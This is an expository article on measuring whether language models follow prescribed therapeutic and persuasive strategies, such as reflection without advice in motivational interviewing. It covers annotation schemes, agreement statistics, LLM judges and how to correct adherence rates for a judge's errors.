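# How reliably language models follow therapeutic and rhetorical strategies

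## What does it mean to ask a language model to follow a strategy?

People who use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude in counselling, coaching or fundraising often want to control how the model talks as well as what it talks about. A counselling service may want the model to reflect a client's feelings without making suggestions, and a campaign may want it to appeal to shared values rather than fear. Reflecting a feeling and appealing to shared values are *strategies*, which are types of conversational or argumentative move defined by their function. *Adherence* is the degree to which a model's output uses the prescribed strategy and avoids any that the instruction rules out.

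Suppose a client in a stop-smoking programme writes, "I only smoke five a day now," and the operator has told the model to answer with a reflection and give no advice. A reflection says back to clients something they have said. The term comes from motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling method that draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids unsolicited advice. The model might reply, "That's fantastic progress, well done! For the last five, you could try nicotine gum," which praises the client and gives advice. A reply that follows the instruction is "You're smoking a lot less than you used to."

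The nicotine-gum reply is fluent, relevant and kind, and many clients would be glad to get it, but it fails in two ways. First, it contains no reflection. It opens with praise, which MI counsellors call an affirmation, and although the operator did not forbid praise, it is not a substitute for a reflection. Second, the reply gives advice, which the operator did forbid and the client did not ask for.

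Praise and reflection can be hard to tell apart. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) gives "You've made a huge cut in your smoking" as an example of an affirmation, though it carries almost the same information as the conforming reply. The affirmation credits the client with an achievement, while the reflection restates what the client has just reported. When a sentence could be heard either way, the manual instructs coders to ask whether the client has already said it.

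### How a model comes by its habits

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more probable. To produce a reply, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the text so far and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply y, then

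P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model trained only to predict text continues it plausibly but doesn't reliably do what people ask. So developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and then on comparisons in which people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two replies is better. This training makes the preferred kinds of reply more probable. People who judge answers to everyday questions tend to like warmth, encouragement and usable tips, so a model tuned on their judgements probably learns to praise and advise by default.

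Some early chat models leaned heavily towards encouragement. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 pick a strategy for the next turn of several thousand emotional-support conversations and then write the reply. It picked affirmation and reassurance 60% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the human supporters in the same turns, and picked asking a question 1.4% of the time, compared with 16.6%. Newer models have long since replaced that version, and the figures alone don't show which stage of training produced the habit.

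An operator's instruction is more text in x that makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. It has to work against whatever habits the model has. Adding "give no advice" makes the nicotine-gum reply less likely, but not impossible. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to take the instruction into account, though they also generate that reasoning token by token.

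### Surface constraints and strategy-level constraints

A simple program can check *surface constraints* such as "use at most thirty words" and "answer in the form of a list" by counting the words or looking for the list. Counting words is not enough to check a *strategy-level constraint* such as "give a reflection and no advice", which specifies which strategy a reply, text or conversation must use, and sometimes which it must avoid.

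Searching for telltale words is only partly effective at identifying advice. Miller and colleagues note that advice usually contains expressions such as "should", "consider" or "you could", and a program could look for those. It would catch "You could ask your friends not to drink at your house", which the manual codes as advice. But the manual codes "Could you ask your friends not to drink at your house?" as a closed question. If a client has just said they feel they should quit, "You feel you should quit" is a reflection, but the program would wrongly flag it as advice.

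Nearly identical sentences can also have different functions in different contexts. In one example that the manual codes as a reflection, a client is dismayed at having lost a good job by partying, and the counsellor answers, "It seems like a high price to pay for a good time." In another, the client claims not to care about losing a job through drink. The counsellor says almost the same thing, but the manual codes it as a confrontation because the counsellor is now disagreeing.

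There is also no single right answer to compare a reply with. If a client says "The court sent me here", the counsellor has dozens of correct replies. One is "That's why you're here", a simple reflection that adds nothing. Another is "That's the only reason you're here", which the manual counts as a complex reflection because it amplifies what the client said.

### The main lists of strategies

Most researchers take their list of strategies from one of a few existing schemes and their test conversations from the datasets that go with those schemes.

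For emotional support, the usual source is ESConv. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced this collection of 1,053 conversations between crowd workers. In each conversation, one worker described a real problem and another, who had passed a training course, played the supporter. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the course. The scheme has three stages (exploration of the problem, comforting, and action) and eight strategies: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, information, and "others". For example, "I understand how anxious you are" is a reflection of feelings, while "I feel the same way! I also don't know what to say to strangers" is self-disclosure.

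Liu and colleagues adapted the scheme from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. They replaced Hill's middle stage, insight, with comforting because they judged that reinterpreting someone's behaviour was too risky for amateurs. The order of the stages is only a guide. In the data, questions come mostly early and suggestions later, while comforting strategies such as affirmation keep a fairly steady share throughout. The dataset is still widely used, and *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of AI systems for emotional support, covers eight studies built on it.

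For motivational interviewing (MI), researchers mostly use the skill codes that clinicians already use to assess human counsellors. Version 2.1 of the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), published in 2008, sorts everything a counsellor says into 15 categories, including Reflect, Affirm and Advise. Coders must also record whether a reflection is simple or complex and whether the counsellor gave advice with the client's permission. Advice counts as given with permission if the counsellor first asks, for example, "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" Houck, Moyers and colleagues later merged this version with a related system that records the order in which client and counsellor speak, in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*.

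Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps clients examine and revise unhelpful thoughts and behaviour through a structure that extends beyond any single remark. A typical session opens with a mood check and an agreed agenda, reviews what the client practised since last time, works on a particular thought or situation, and ends with a new task for the week. To work on a thought, the client first names it ("my boss ignored me, so I'm about to be fired"), then looks at the evidence for and against it, and finally arrives at a more balanced version. A model that supplies the balanced version in its first reply has written a good CBT sentence but left out the steps the client was meant to work through.

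In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired crowd workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 dialogues. In 300 of them, research assistants labelled the persuader's sentences with ten strategies, seven appeals and three inquiries. In a credibility appeal, the persuader cites the charity's record or a reputable source. In self-modelling, the persuader offers themselves as an example ("I will match your donation"). In a source-related inquiry, the persuader asks whether the other person has heard of the charity. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) extends the labelling to all 1,017 dialogues with the help of language models.

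The labels in these collections record different things. ESConv supporters picked a strategy from the menu before writing a message, so the labels record what the writer meant to do, although reviewers later corrected a small number of them. MISC codes and the PersuasionForGood labels record what an observer thought the speaker was doing. The categories also differ. Self-disclosure is a separate strategy in ESConv, but the MISC includes it under giving information. An instruction to "use an affirmation" or "avoid self-disclosure" therefore means little until someone states whose definition applies.

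### Choosing the move and making it

Kang and colleagues describe a supportive reply as the outcome of two draws. Let I be the background, meaning what the help-seeker reported about their problem and feelings before the chat. Let C be the conversation so far, S a strategy and R the reply. Then

S ~ P(S | I, C)

R ~ P(R | I, C, S)

where "~" means "is drawn from". The model first draws a strategy, with probabilities that depend on the background and the conversation. It then draws a reply, with probabilities that depend on the strategy too. Liu and colleagues had already built the same idea into their 2021 models, which learned to produce a marker for the strategy before the first word of the reply, so that every later word depended on it.

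When an operator prescribes the strategy, S is given instead of drawn. In other systems, a separate component called a *strategy planner* picks the next strategy and passes it to the model that writes the reply. Either way, the writing model has to receive the strategy in some form. In *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) turned each strategy label into a plain sentence, such as "The Persuader uses a logical appeal", and placed it in the conversation just before the turn the model had to write.

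Such a translation can change the strategy. Wang and colleagues define foot-in-the-door as asking for a small donation and following up with a larger request once the other person is willing. Chen and colleagues translated it as telling the other person how useful even small donations are. A model could follow that sentence exactly and never make the larger request.

Separating the two draws lets us say what went wrong in a bad reply. In a failure of *selection*, the model chose a strategy that did not suit that point in the conversation. For example, offering suggestions while a help-seeker is still explaining what happened is the wrong choice, however good the suggestions are. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by having people chat with two variants of a small BlenderBot chatbot. One predicted its strategies from the conversation, and the other picked them at random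 in the proportions found in ESConv. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the predicting variant 56 times and the random one 36 times. The random variant used about the right mixture of strategies, so the two differed mainly in when they used each one.

In a failure of *execution*, the strategy was right, or at least prescribed, but the reply did not follow it. The nicotine-gum reply is an example, because the operator had already chosen the strategy and the model did not carry it out. Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect planner would not rule out such errors, because the model that writes the reply may still act on the wrong intention.

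The reply alone often doesn't show whether a model chose a poor strategy or carried one out badly. If a model that was free to choose gives unwanted advice, it may have decided to advise, or it may have tried to do something else and failed. It helps to have the model state its strategy first. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gave a model the recent conversation and definitions of the motivational interviewing codes, then asked it to predict the counsellor's next strategy and write the turn accordingly. Evaluators could then judge the prediction and the wording separately.

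Even so, the judgements will be imperfect. When Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether replies matched their labels, the workers said that only 85% of the human-written replies in ESConv and 83% in PersuasionForGood did. Some of the labels and some of the workers' verdicts are presumably wrong. A model that scored 100% against the labels would therefore reproduce the mistakes in them.

*Persistence* means continuing to follow the strategy over many turns. The formula for a single reply does not cover this, so the context needs a turn number. At turn t the model draws its reply from P(R | I, Cₜ, S), where Cₜ holds everything said so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Even a small error rate per turn can make a slip likely over a whole conversation. Supporters in ESConv wrote about 14 messages per conversation. If a model had a 95% chance of obeying "no advice" in each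 turn, independently of the others, its chance of getting through 14 turns without a slip would be 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Real turns are not independent, because advice stays in the context and may make further advice more likely.

### Including a move and excluding others

The two draws assign one strategy to each reply, but people often make several moves in one turn. The schemes handle this differently. Liu and colleagues encouraged supporters to send a separate message for each strategy. Wang and colleagues labelled single sentences because they found that half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. Under the MISC, coders split a turn into complete thoughts and give each one a code, so "You seem disappointed that you haven't quit, but you've made a fantastic effort" counts as a reflection and an affirmation.

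A model might also tell the client who smokes five cigarettes a day, "You're smoking a lot less than you used to. Nicotine gum might help with the last five." The first sentence is a reflection, so a check for reflections alone would pass this reply, even though suggesting nicotine gum breaks the instruction.

Let M(R) be the set of moves in the reply R, Q the set of moves that the instruction requires, and F the set that it forbids. The reply includes what it should if M(R) contains every move in Q, and excludes what it should if M(R) contains no move in F. For "a reflection and no advice", Q contains reflection and F contains advice, so a reply that reflects and then asks an open question meets both conditions. The same reply fails "only a reflection", which requires M(R) = Q. A bare "use a reflection" could allow other moves or rule them out, and the person who writes the instruction may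 not have decided which.

Long replies make it harder to leave out moves the strategy doesn't call for, since each extra sentence is another chance to add unwanted advice. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, giving GPT-4 the strategy cut the average length of its replies by more than half on one of the two MI datasets. Shorter replies leave less room for unwanted moves but can still include them.

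Broad labels can hide a move that isn't part of the requested strategy. The AnnoMI dataset gives each counsellor turn a single broad label, while BiMISC allows several finer ones. Sun and colleagues show the same turn about smoking labelled under both schemes. BiMISC's labels are an affirmation, a piece of information and a complex reflection, but AnnoMI's scheme labels the whole turn as a reflection.

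## How can one tell whether a reply follows the strategy?

To check whether a reply follows an instruction, researchers have to identify the strategies in the reply. They use trained human coders, classifiers and, increasingly, other language models to do this. Many studies skip this step and instead compare the reply's wording with what a human supporter wrote at the same point in the conversation.

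### Overlap with a reference reply

The usual measures of overlap are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. BLEU counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises replies that are too short. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, then pairs the closest words, so a paraphrase can score well. *CARE* (2026) used all three to compare model replies with those of human counsellors in Hebrew and Arabic online support.

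Suppose the reference reply to the client who is down to five cigarettes a day is "You're smoking a lot less than you used to," and a model writes, "You're smoking a lot less than you used to, so try nicotine gum." The reference contains 9 of the model's 13 words and 8 of its 12 adjacent word pairs. BLEU-2, the geometric mean of those two proportions, is 0.68, a very high score for a reply that breaks the ban on advice. "These days it's just five" is a reflection and follows the instruction, but it scores zero because it has no word in common with the reference. BERTScore would probably rate that reply higher. The advice would hardly lower the first reply's BERTScore, though, because it takes up only four words.

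The same thing happens in real tests. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) had eight systems write whole supporter turns for ESConv conversations and name the strategies they were using. The system with the highest BLEU-2 (10.4 out of 100) was a version of BlenderBot that predicted a strategy label alongside every word. It reproduced the human supporter's sequence of strategies in only 2.2% of turns, the lowest of the eight. A version that planned each message before writing it matched the sequence most often, in 19.1% of turns, but its BLEU-2 was about half as high.

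### When several strategies are right

Matching the recorded strategy is not a good target either. Six raters with a psychology background scored replies from five of the systems and from the human supporters. The planning version came last, with an overall score of 3.8 out of 7. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 5.6, although it had the lowest BLEU-2 score and matched the recorded strategy in only 4% of turns. The human supporters scored 4.4. Bai and colleagues conclude that one conversation may allow several valid sequences of strategies. The results are weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 chose better strategies than the human supporters, because the test covered only 25 conversations and the raters said they tended to favour long, comprehensive replies.

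Suppose that reflecting and asking a question are equally good at some moment, and that human supporters pick each of them half the time. A model that always makes one of these two moves will match the recorded label only 50% of the time, even though it never chooses badly.

The problem is worse when a turn contains several strategies. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports two or more strategies in 17.7% of supporter turns in the 1,300-conversation release of ESConv. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave partial credit, based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one sequence into the other. If the supporter asked, reflected and suggested while the model only asked and suggested, one insertion is needed to match a sequence of three, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. This scores near misses more fairly,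 but the recorded sequence still counts as the only right answer.

Asking experts which strategy is best doesn't necessarily produce a better standard for judging replies. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts judged which CBT principle they preferred for a response, and their agreement was close to chance for every model tested. This disagreement matters little when an operator has prescribed the strategy, because the coder only has to compare the reply with the instruction.

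### Human coders and Cohen's kappa

People trained on a coding manual can recognise a reflection in any wording, so researchers usually treat their codes as the standard for checking other methods. Coders disagree, though, and their percentage agreement can overstate how reliable they are. If a move is rare, two coders who hardly ever record it will agree on nearly every turn.

Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this. Let pₒ be the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each scattered the same number of labels at random. Then

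κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, supply a good example. Two certified MI facilitators and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each coded 72 messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions, in which a facilitator talked to a chatbot playing an adolescent. For complex reflections, which go beyond the literal content of what the client said, the published totals imply this table:

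| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Coder 1: no | 1 | 67 | 68 |
| Total | 3 | 69 | 72 |

The two people agree on 2 + 67 = 69 messages, so pₒ is 69/72, or 0.958. By chance, both would say yes with probability 4/72 × 3/72 and both would say no with probability 68/72 × 69/72. These add up to a pₑ of 0.907, which gives a kappa of 0.55.

GPT-4.1 found no complex reflections at all. It agreed with coder 2 on the 69 messages where coder 2 also found none, so the raw agreement is again 95.8%. But pₑ is now also 0.958, so kappa is 0. Percentage agreement alone would make a judge that never finds the strategy look as good as a second human expert.

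Kappa can also understate agreement. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), a study of answers to hospital patients' questions, warns that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when the labels are very lopsided. In the MI data, coder 2 marked one message as a confrontation and coder 1 marked none, and that single disagreement makes kappa 0. Small counts make the other figures imprecise too. The 95% confidence interval around that 0.55 runs from 0.10 to 1.00.

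How well people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. The two facilitators' agreement was 0.91 for giving information but only 0.25 for simple reflections. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with two years of counselling training rated single counsellor replies for "goal persistence". Their average weighted kappa, which treats near misses as milder disagreements, was 0.13. Two automatic judges reached 0.73 with each other on the same scale, but one of them reached only 0.38 against the median human rating. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. A single reply may also contain too little information to judge persistence.

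### Clinical fidelity scales

Clinicians tend to score a whole session, or a long stretch of one. They usually want to measure *fidelity*, which covers both adherence to a treatment protocol and competence in delivering it.

The standard instrument for motivational interviewing is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), now in version 4.2. Coders give four ratings from 1 to 5, for encouraging the client's talk of change, softening talk of staying the same, partnership and empathy. In the *Feasibility pilot of a novel coaching intervention to optimize cannabis use*, coders rated a random 20-minute segment of each session. Coders who use the full instrument also count behaviours to calculate the percentage of reflections that are complex and the ratio of reflections to questions. "Fair" practice requires 40% complex reflections and one reflection per question, while "good"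 practice requires 50% and two per question. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a review of MI for vets, cautions that these thresholds come from expert consensus and have no empirical basis.

Language models can easily exceed the thresholds, but it is unclear what their high scores mean. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B rewrite the counsellor's turns in 34 real addiction sessions. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, against 39% for the human expert, who therefore fell just short of "fair". The expert's median turn was 7 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 27 to 46. A short, plain reflection is often sensible in a live conversation, but it lowers the percentage of complex reflections. The clients' lines stayed the same whatever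 the models wrote, so the scores can't show how a real client would have responded to the models' reflections.

The equivalent for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). It covers 11 skills, including setting an agenda, assigning homework and guided discovery (using questions to lead clients to their own conclusions). Raters score each skill from 0 to 6. A low mark for homework could mean that the therapist forgot to assign it or assigned it clumsily, so an operator can't tell from the total score whether a model skipped a required step.

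Experts agree much more closely when rating some of these skills than others. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) asked two licensed CBT practitioners to rate 116 short dialogues between models and simulated patients. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that suits graded scales), was 0.72 for pacing, 0.70 for homework and 0.66 for feedback, but only 0.23 for guided discovery.

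Studies of chatbots often shorten the CTRS. *DMT-CBT* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate six of the scale's skills, including guided discovery. It left out pacing, homework and feedback, the three skills on which Huang and colleagues' practitioners agreed most. Its scores therefore depend on some of the harder judgements and are not comparable with scores on the full scale.

### Classifiers and language models as judges

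A strategy classifier is a model trained on labelled replies to assign the same labels to new ones. It is cheap and consistent, but it also learns the mistakes in its training data, and crowd workers dispute roughly one in seven ESConv labels. Cardozo and colleagues note that neural classifiers from 2016 reached kappas above 0.50 for questions, affirmations and giving information in MI sessions, and between 0.30 and 0.50 for reflections.

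An *LLM judge* is a language model that labels or scores another system's output, usually with the coding manual in its prompt. It needs no labelled training set. In Cardozo and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 scored 0.91 with both facilitators on giving information, between 0.66 and 0.77 on affirmations and open questions, and zero on complex reflections. It could therefore check compliance with "give no information" fairly well but would be useless for checking "give a complex reflection". The test covered two sessions and 72 messages, so this is a pilot result for one older model.

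Huang and colleagues also built a judge for the CTRS. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners', so it put the dialogues in roughly the same order as they did. But the correlation would be the same if the judge scored every dialogue two points too high, so it is little evidence that the judge can tell whether a model has reached a required standard.

Some judges score much more generously than others. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which clients deliberately relive a painful memory and the therapist avoids soothing them out of it. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored about 1,000 replies. They agreed closely on whether a reply acknowledged the client's distress (kappa 0.87) but poorly on whether it was therapeutically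 appropriate (0.27). They agreed no more than chance on whether it avoided false reassurance.

Opus gave the replies an average of 0.52 out of 1 for appropriateness, and GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Suhas BN and colleagues attribute the gap to Opus penalising replies that interrupted the exposure, while GPT-5.4 rewarded their warmth. An operator could therefore get a very different adherence figure for the same replies by switching judges. The three judges agreed much more on structured CBT exercises, with an overall kappa of 0.70, so the disagreement seems to come from open-ended replies.

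### Scoring real therapy for psychosis

Most of these tests use short or simulated conversations. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*. They recorded 318 hour-long CBT sessions with people who had schizophrenia or related conditions. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, which has 60 yes-or-no items in ten categories. An item counts as met if the therapist did what it describes or was right to leave it out. Both supervisors rated ten of the sessions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.71.

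Pillai and colleagues then had three small models that can run on a clinic's own computers score the same transcripts. They varied how many items a model scored at once and whether it had to find evidence before scoring. They preferred Qwen3.5-9B, which scored one category at a time after extracting the relevant passages and had a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors. The highest kappa, 0.50, came from the larger Gemma4-26B, which scored all 60 items together and then revised its answers after a critique. Both kappas were far below that of the two humans.

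Qwen's accuracy varied sharply by category. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on items the therapist met and on items the therapist missed) was 0.72 overall, and guessing would score 0.50. It reached 0.87 for social skills training, which involves visible steps such as a role play, but only 0.53 to 0.55 for guided discovery, feedback and collaboration.

As a further check, Pillai and colleagues ran Qwen on 102 sessions from a separate trial in which one therapist delivered both CBT and plain supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored significantly higher on four of the five CBT-specific skills, and guided discovery was again the exception. This shows that the scores reflect a real difference, but telling CBT from supportive contact is easier than telling good CBT from mediocre CBT. Pillai and colleagues also chose the best set-up using the same 30 sessions on which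 they reported its accuracy, so the reported accuracy is probably a little too high. The therapists were also all human, and a model that rates their transcripts accurately may still overrate a chatbot's long, warm replies.

### Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge decides that 80% of a model's replies follow the strategy. Some of those passes are mistakes, and so are some of the fails. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of conforming replies that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of non-conforming replies that it fails. The observed rate mixes correct and mistaken passes:

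observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. With an observed rate of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. Keeping the first two numbers and changing the specificity gives:

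| Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 |

The answer changes little while the judge is fairly strict, then drops sharply. In the bottom row, the judge passes 80% of bad replies, so a model that never follows the strategy would also score 80%.

A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 gives a raw score that is too low when the true rate is above 75% and too high when it is below. An observed rate of 40%, for example, would mean a true rate of only 17%. Uncorrected scores therefore make weak models look better than they are and shrink the apparent gap between weak and strong ones.

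When a score is very high, the judge's specificity makes a large difference only if it is very low. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, report that an automatic coder found 98% of their GPT-4o chatbot's utterances consistent with MI. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would pass only about 90% of a perfect model's replies, so this coder's sensitivity is presumably close to 1. If it is 1, the true rate is 97% at a specificity of 0.70 but 80% at a specificity of 0.10.

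To estimate specificity, researchers need replies that break the instruction, and a good model produces few of them. Jha and colleagues faced a similar shortage when checking their human coders, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a directive therapist in 15 extra transcripts. Even with 100 hand-coded replies that follow the instruction and 100 that break it, the 0.83 in the example is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula.

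The correction is least stable when the judge is poor, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For Qwen3.5-9B on the psychosis scale, a balanced accuracy of 0.72 makes this divisor 0.44. For guided discovery the divisor is 0.10, which magnifies any error in the numerator tenfold. The correction also relies on the human labels being correct. That is reasonable for giving information, but when trained coders reach a kappa of only 0.13, there is hardly a true rate to estimate.

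Correcting for a judge's errors can also distort a comparison between two models if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose models A and B both follow the strategy 60% of the time, but B's replies are warmer and the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 on A's replies to 0.50 on B's. With sensitivity at 0.90 for both, the judge passes 66% of A's replies and 74% of B's. If researchers measured the judge's errors only on A and apply the same correction to both models, the estimates become 60% for A and 73% for B, which widens the false gap from 8 to 13 percentage points.

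Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of mismatch in real data, though for exam questions rather than counselling. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one subject, applying the same correction to two models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before using the same correction for them all, which means hand-coding a sample of replies from every model compared.

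## When told which counselling or persuasion move to make next, does the model make it?

When an operator or a planner supplies the strategy, the model only has to carry it out. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), a since-retired OpenAI model. The prompt began with the help-seeker's emotion, type of problem and account of the situation for emotional support, or with a few facts about Save the Children for charity persuasion. The rest was the conversation so far, with a plain-sentence description of the strategy before every supporter or persuader turn, including the one to be written. InstructGPT saw no complete example conversations and had no extra training for the task.

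Chen and colleagues sampled 100 turns each from ESConv and PersuasionForGood and had InstructGPT write its own version of each turn, using the strategy the original was labelled with. Fine-tuned versions of two small language models also wrote the same turns, BlenderBot for ESConv and BART for PersuasionForGood. Crowd workers read the replies in pairs, alongside definitions of the strategies, and judged whether each reply matched its label.

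| Replies that matched the prescribed strategy | Fine-tuned model | Original human reply | Prompted InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| Charity persuasion | 88% | 83% | 89% |

InstructGPT's seven-point lead over BlenderBot on emotional support was its only statistically significant lead. Its leads over the human replies could be due to chance, and on persuasion it was level with the fine-tuned model. Describing the strategy in one sentence therefore worked at least as well as training a model on thousands of labelled turns. Workers also rated InstructGPT's emotional-support replies as more engaging than BlenderBot's (3.81 against 3.55 out of 5).

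The workers rejected about one in six of the human replies that the labels came from, so a model's score of 89% may be near the maximum for this test.

Chen and colleagues also looked at 17 emotional-support comparisons in which workers rejected the human reply. In 13 of them, workers accepted InstructGPT's reply for the same label, so in those cases the label was usable and the human reply was probably a poor example of it.

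The wording of the prompt may explain some of InstructGPT's own failures to use the requested strategy. For the crowd workers, self-disclosure meant that the supporter describes similar experiences of their own, but the prompt asked only for "a statement relating to the Patient", which a model can provide without disclosing anything. The prompt's sentences for restatement and for reflection of feelings both told the model to acknowledge the help-seeker's feelings, so they did little to distinguish the two strategies. The single score for all eight strategies doesn't show whether the model did worse on these three than on the rest.

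### Which moves come out as asked

*Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives separate figures for eight strategies, most of them from motivational interviewing. The researchers built a practice tool that suggests replies to volunteer counsellors on 7 Cups, an online peer-support platform. To write the replies, they fine-tuned DialoGPT, a small dialogue model based on GPT-2, on conversations that help-seekers had rated five out of five. DialoGPT receives the last five messages and a marker for the strategy, and a classifier then checks whether its reply uses that strategy.

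| Strategy | Adherence | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (brief acknowledgements) | 94.8% | 2.0 |
| Open question | 93.0% | 8.0 |
| Introduction or greeting | 92.5% | 4.7 |
| Closed question | 88.0% | 10.8 |
| Support | 80.9% | 11.0 |
| Affirmation | 76.6% | 12.3 |
| Persuasion with permission | 68.0% | 13.8 |
| Reflection | 64.2% | 13.4 |

Adherence falls almost steadily as the moves get longer. A greeting or an open question is usually recognisable from its first few words. A reflection has to pick out something the client said or implied and rephrase it. In persuasion with permission, the counsellor has to argue for something and also either ask permission to do so or stress that the choice is the client's.

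These percentages depend heavily on the classifier. Hsu and colleagues used the same set of classifiers to label the training conversations and to check the replies, so DialoGPT learned the classifiers' version of each strategy, including their mistakes, which probably raises the scores. But classifiers are worse at recognising reflections than questions, which would lower the reflection score even if the replies were fine.

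*CAMI* (2025), which describes a counselling chatbot for motivational interviewing, shows how hard it is to label counsellors' utterances. GPT-4o correctly labelled 53.6% of them in the AnnoMI dataset and 47.2% in another dataset. A fine-tuned classifier alone reached 56.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when the classifier shortlisted five labels and GPT-4o chose among them.

GPT-4 did much better than DialoGPT on reflections. In *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections*, Brown, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions about smoking with clients' answers and asked for either a simple or a complex reflection. Three reviewers who had studied motivational interviewing (MI) assessed each of 122 replies, 61 of each type. By majority vote, reviewers accepted all the replies as consistent with MI, and judged 97% of the simple reflections and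 87% of the complex ones to be the type requested.

That is about two failures against eight, a difference that could be due to chance. In every failed complex reflection, GPT-4 restated the answer without adding anything the reviewers counted as an inference. When Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the replies instead of the reviewers, it accepted only 74% of the complex ones. The test was also easy, because the context was a single question and answer, with no long conversation to pull the model towards another move.

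Newer models may have the opposite difficulty. About 96% of the reflections that Jha and colleagues got from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and Gemma 3 were complex. It may be harder to get only a plain restatement from such models, but a test like Brown and colleagues' would be needed to find out.

### Moves about the speaker's own life

Self-disclosure is difficult for a different reason. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), psychologists compared CBT sessions by human peer counsellors with sessions by language models. One psychologist thought a peer counsellor had gained "a tremendous amount of credibility" by connecting their own experiences with the client's. The psychologists saw self-disclosure as a major barrier for the models, because a model can't use such techniques without deceiving the client.

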